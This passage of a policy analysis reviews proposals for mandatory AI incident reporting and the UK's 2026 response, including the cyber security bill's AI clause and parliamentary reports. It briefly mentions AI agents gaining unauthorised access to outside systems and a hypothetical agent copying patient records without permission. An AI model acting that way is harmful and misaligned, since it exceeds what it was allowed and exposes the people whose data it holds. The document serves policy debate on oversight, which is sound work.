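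GovAI recommends seven changes. Mandatory reporting should cover near misses and what models do during training, evaluation and internal use. Serious enough events should lead to an independent investigation. To make investigation possible, the law should specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an action to a particular agent. Governments should try "safe harbour" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Developers should have to plan how they will fix a failure, and someone should check that they do so and pass the lessons on.

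Two requirements would have made the most difference here: covering incidents during testing, and independent investigation. If California's law had covered testing, with a threshold low enough to include the breach, the state would have been entitled to a report. An independent investigation would have given outsiders a way to test OpenAI's explanation. Neither requirement would have led to earlier detection of the breach. Matias and Zhang note that after it became public, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This suggests that a reporting duty needs to include a duty to look for incidents.

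### Objections to a mandate

Reporting takes firms time and money, and nobody can yet say whether the benefits justify it. Wei and Heim did not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis, and they accept that other policies might achieve the same goals better. To limit the burden in an emergency, they suggest requiring a brief notice at first and letting the company add its findings later. Government would need money too, because an agency with too few experts would struggle to use the reports it demanded. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues, while Amazon's investment in Anthropic was worth $4 billion.

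Trivial reports could overwhelm that agency. By one estimate from healthcare, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, so GovAI's wish to make them reportable conflicts with Gailmard and colleagues' advice to start narrowly. The conflict is smaller if the duty applies to a few large developers and lists specific behaviour, such as an agent gaining access to an outside company's systems without permission. A developer with thousands of such events would have a problem that officials ought to know about.

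Lawyers may advise a company to write less down. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the courts could not obtain the reports. The founder of the AI Incident Database thinks work on safety data is probably at an impasse unless companies bring their legal and engineering departments closer together. Protecting those who report would help, but with too much protection a company could escape responsibility by reporting its own failures. A sensible compromise would be to keep the report out of court while leaving victims free to sue over the event and prove it from other records. Victims would then need those records, which makes GovAI's proposed duty to preserve data essential.

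Many firms already have reporting duties. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Gailmard and colleagues therefore propose reporting AI failures through existing channels where possible. Faulty medical devices, for example, would be reported to the medical regulator. A central office would connect related cases.

Britain's existing channels would miss some AI failures. When asked in March 2026 whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would capture new kinds of AI failure in critical infrastructure, the minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to its wider duty on essential services to report harmful cyber incidents, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But written evidence on the bill, published by the UK Parliament, criticised its exclusion of the public sector. If a benefits system wrongly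 stopped payments, the bill probably wouldn't cover it, because the system is a public service and the failure involved no cyberattack.

Britain also has limited power over developers based abroad, whose staff and logs may be out of reach. OpenAI's notice to the EU shows that an American company will report to a foreign authority, though the EU is a much larger market. Britain could make reporting a condition of selling there, and CLTR's proposed power to restrict access to a model would help enforce that condition. It could also ask for copies of reports filed in other countries. The White House said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and Hoefer reports that officials are designing a process for this. Unless Britain has its own reporting duty or an agreement to share reports, the US government might learn of a failure that affected British users before the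 British government does.

Matias and Zhang object that laws aimed at frontier developers are misdirected. New York's RAISE Act defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, which are poor guides to how much freedom an agent has or what tools it can use. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a self-spreading computer worm. When people download a model and run it themselves, its developer may never learn of a failure.

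They propose collecting reports from every stage of the supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents, and deciding what counts as risky based on autonomy, setting and tool use. They would also make reporting less burdensome, because they think the New York law gives some actors a reason to avoid it. This would widen coverage considerably, but it would also bring back the burden and volume of reports that limiting the duty to a few large developers avoids. The government could require reports from those developers and from deployers in high-risk settings, and offer everyone else a simple voluntary channel. Someone who deliberately uses an open model to cause harm will not report it under any scheme, so the government would have to rely on victims and security researchers to report those cases.

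## How have ministers, Parliament and commentators responded?

The Guardian, Computing, Verdict and Digital Watch all covered the 2024 paper. Commentators from industry included Ekaterina Almasque, an investor, and Ivana Bartoletti of Wipro, an IT services company. Both work in businesses that AI rules would affect. Progress in government was slow for two years, then very fast in the autumn of 2026.

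### The law that Labour promised

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, in which a government sets out its planned laws, made a similar commitment that month. Such a law would have been an obvious place for a duty to report incidents. The government's reply to MPs on AI policy was published on 10 January 2025 in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, Keir Starmer's government never introduced a bill to regulate the most powerful models, and Andy Burnham's had not done so by mid-October 2026.

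The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content. When Rough wrote, they had not used this power, and their main approach was still to hold international summits and fund the AI Security Institute.

Shaffer Shane had wanted DSIT to collect and investigate incidents, but Burnham's new administration then abolished the department. The change prompted an urgent question in the House of Lords, and *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) described pressure on ministers to clarify their funding and strategy for AI and science. By October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was making statements from the Cabinet Office, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport was helping to plan for AI incidents. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reported directly to the Prime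 Minister. Any of these bodies could run an incident database, but none was as natural a choice as DSIT had been.

### What changed in autumn 2026

The summer's intrusions, including the one at Hugging Face, made AI incidents an urgent matter for ministers. Narayan spoke to the Commons about AI agents on 7 September. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI safety law and an oversight body with real powers. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wanted regulation to cover the entire AI supply chain.

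On 8 October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were presenting Britain as a global leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

Four days later, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords. The changes would aim to protect essential services better against AI-driven cyberattacks and loss of control. Ministers would look at how to identify and report near misses, and how to understand AI incidents well enough to share lessons and prevent further harm.

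This is close to the learning system that Shaffer Shane described in 2024, although the statement does not mention CLTR. The statement also committed ministers to very little. In a press release issued the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office said that the government would work through the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out any measures.

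Narayan was firmer about emergencies, announcing the first steps towards a specialist capability for serious incidents involving AI agents. Computer Weekly likened it to first responders. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the AI Security Institute and the digital department were drawing up plans to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain the danger and help those affected. According to the Cabinet Office, such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. That makes early notice especially valuable, but the Cabinet Office did not say in its statement who would have to give it.

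The same statement shows how much the government still depended on goodwill. Ministers had spent several weeks talking to AI companies and the US government, partly at a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland, to keep the institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. Narayan reported that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks.

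### The AI clause in the cyber security bill

The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October, and the Lords agreed the new clause on 26 October. The clause is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow.

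The clause is part of a bill about essential services. The existing rules cover drinking water, transport, energy, health, digital infrastructure and some digital services, according to the UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*. The Bill adds data centres and the larger managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT). Several MPs questioned this scope in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*. Narayan replied that the government had deliberately kept the scope narrow to focus on services whose failure would pose an imminent threat to life.

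AI developers are not on that list, but the clause could reach them through their customers. Smith (2026), in the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company uses its model or builds on one whose weights anyone can download. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to run tests, and impose sanctions if it refused. On this reading, the maker of a companion app used only by private individuals would probably remain outside the regime, even if the app harmed many of them.

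Under the Bill's general rules, a regulated organisation would have to send an initial notification within 24 hours of learning of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both the relevant regulator and the NCSC would receive notifications. Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators would then have to tell any customers the incident had probably harmed, and keep them informed as it developed.

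Suppose a company running hospital IT gives an AI agent some maintenance work, and the agent copies patient records to an outside server without permission. If the incident was significant enough, the company would have to report it to the Information Commissioner and warn the hospitals. This would apply even if no hospital service had stopped, because the Bill extends reporting to significant security incidents that cause no immediate disruption.

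If the agent had tried to copy the records and a safeguard had blocked it, the company might have nothing to report. Narayan said in October that he was considering near misses of this kind. News of the blocked attempt could warn every other hospital using the same agent. The agent's developer would hold much of the evidence, but whether it must contribute to these reports will depend on regulations, which ministers cannot make until the Bill becomes law.

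Two other parts of the Bill affect what the government could do with a report. The first would let the Secretary of State direct regulated organisations to act against an imminent or live threat to national security. This resembles the emergency powers that CLTR requested in 2025, though CLTR wanted ministers to be able to direct AI companies in general. The second, according to Telecompaper, would limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. British officials could therefore exchange lessons with authorities in Brussels and Washington, but not in China, where many of the leading open-weight models come from.

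The Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, and the Bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December.

### Objections to the clause

Smith accepts that AI risks are real and that government has a role in reducing them, but objects that the clause gives ministers very broad discretion over companies anywhere in the world, and that ministers introduced it at the last stage suited to substantial amendments. Smith expected the Lords debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. MPs did consider the Lords amendments a month later, but that stage is usually short. The concern about scrutiny is still fair, because the clause went from ministerial statement to agreed text in two weeks, and much of the substance will come in regulations, which Parliament generally cannot amend.

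Smith also argues that Britain could lose access to the best models if it regulates, because it depends on American and Chinese developers for them. The evidence is GovAI research which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These figures fit the view that stricter rules slow access, but Britain had no general AI law, so something else must explain at least part of its 7%. A duty to report incidents is also a much lighter burden than a requirement to pass tests before release.

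The clause could also be criticised as too narrow, because it focuses on cyber security and essential services and leaves out most of the 2024 paper's concerns. The human rights committee's proposal to regulate the whole supply chain would cover far more of Shaffer Shane's examples, though the committee reported before the government tabled the clause and so was not criticising it.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

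Parliament's most direct support for mandatory reporting came on 18 November in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee has a Labour majority and a Labour chair, Liam Byrne. It found ten critical gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, the sixth of which is the absence of mandatory incident reporting, and made recommendations on each.

The committee praises the AI Security Institute but points out that its work has depended on voluntary cooperation. This does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or give the institute access to new models before release, and it does not settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

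Several of the other gaps would make a reporting duty less useful. Controls are weak on how developers train models and use them internally, the stage at which the 2026 intrusions began. Whistleblowers are poorly protected, though they may be the only source when a company keeps quiet. The government also has no power to halt deployment, so it could receive an alarming report and be unable to act on it.

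The committee agreed its report on 10 November, two weeks after the Lords agreed the AI clause, and still listed mandatory reporting as missing. This suggests its members did not think the clause had filled the gap, though the Bill had yet to pass. They also proposed measures much broader than cyber security, including a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm and a framework of digital rights with remedies for people who are harmed.

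The committee also observes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models and are beyond Britain's jurisdiction, whereas Smith worries that the new clause applies to those firms wherever they are. Both could be right, since a law can apply to a foreign company and still be hard to enforce.

### What the Prime Minister told MPs

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. He quoted a letter he had received the day before, in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it said it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham then set out four principles. The second, transparency, requires developers to "report incidents rapidly", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

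Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed the committee's report, and asked whether the companies would follow them. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that he had been speaking directly to the leading laboratories, and that some people in the industry were worried and thought intervention was needed. Burnham's answer is encouraging, but it does not answer Byrne's question, since a company can support a general principle and still withhold the details of its own failures.

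The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents the four principles as a basis for international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. In the meantime, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent. An international agreement would suit the problem because most of the developers are foreign, but negotiations could take years and may produce only a loose promise. A British reporting law would cover fewer companies in practice but could come sooner.

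Burnham also told MPs that public bodies and private companies had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, but the reports still alerted ministers to a possible change within weeks. No comparable channel exists for the other harms in the 2024 paper, such as bad advice from an AI therapist.

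### Progress on the three recommendations

Shaffer Shane thought that reporting failures in the government's own AI would be the easiest step, perhaps by extending ATRS. Narayan's October statement does not mention ATRS or any scheme for public bodies to report their AI tools' errors. The nearest development came after a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI had probably enabled. He ordered an investigation, asked the department for an expert review with lessons for the rest of government, and commissioned a check of every department's cyber defences. The Prime Minister's Office also promised an amendment to the Bill that would commit ministers to reviewing whether its rules should cover government services.

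These are sensible responses to an attack on a department, but they do not address mistakes by the department's own models. The promised review might lead to a duty on public bodies to report incidents, but only those involving cyber security.

Ministers have partly taken up the recommendation to consult regulators and experts on where the worst gaps are. They plan to consult industry on the AI regulations, and Narayan has promised to involve technical experts and operators. But they had already chosen to legislate through a cyber security bill, so the consultation will mostly concern how to cover incidents in essential services. Shaffer Shane wanted the government to ask first which incidents mattered most. The Commons committee has come closer to doing that, though the ten gaps it identified are mainly missing powers and safeguards, and it did not rank kinds of harm.

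The third recommendation, a central capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, has advanced furthest. The government is planning how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, the AI Security Institute funds CLTR's Loss of Control Observatory, and Burnham has created a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. The Budget added £500 million for purposes that include testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences. Investigation is less developed than response, and Narayan's statement does not propose the pilot database that Shaffer Shane suggested.

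The resemblance alone is not enough reason to credit CLTR with these changes. Rough presents the new response capability as a reaction to the summer's incidents, and the timing supports that explanation. The measures also focus on the kind of failure that made news in 2026, in which an agent breaks into someone else's system, while the less visible harms on Shaffer Shane's list have received much less attention.
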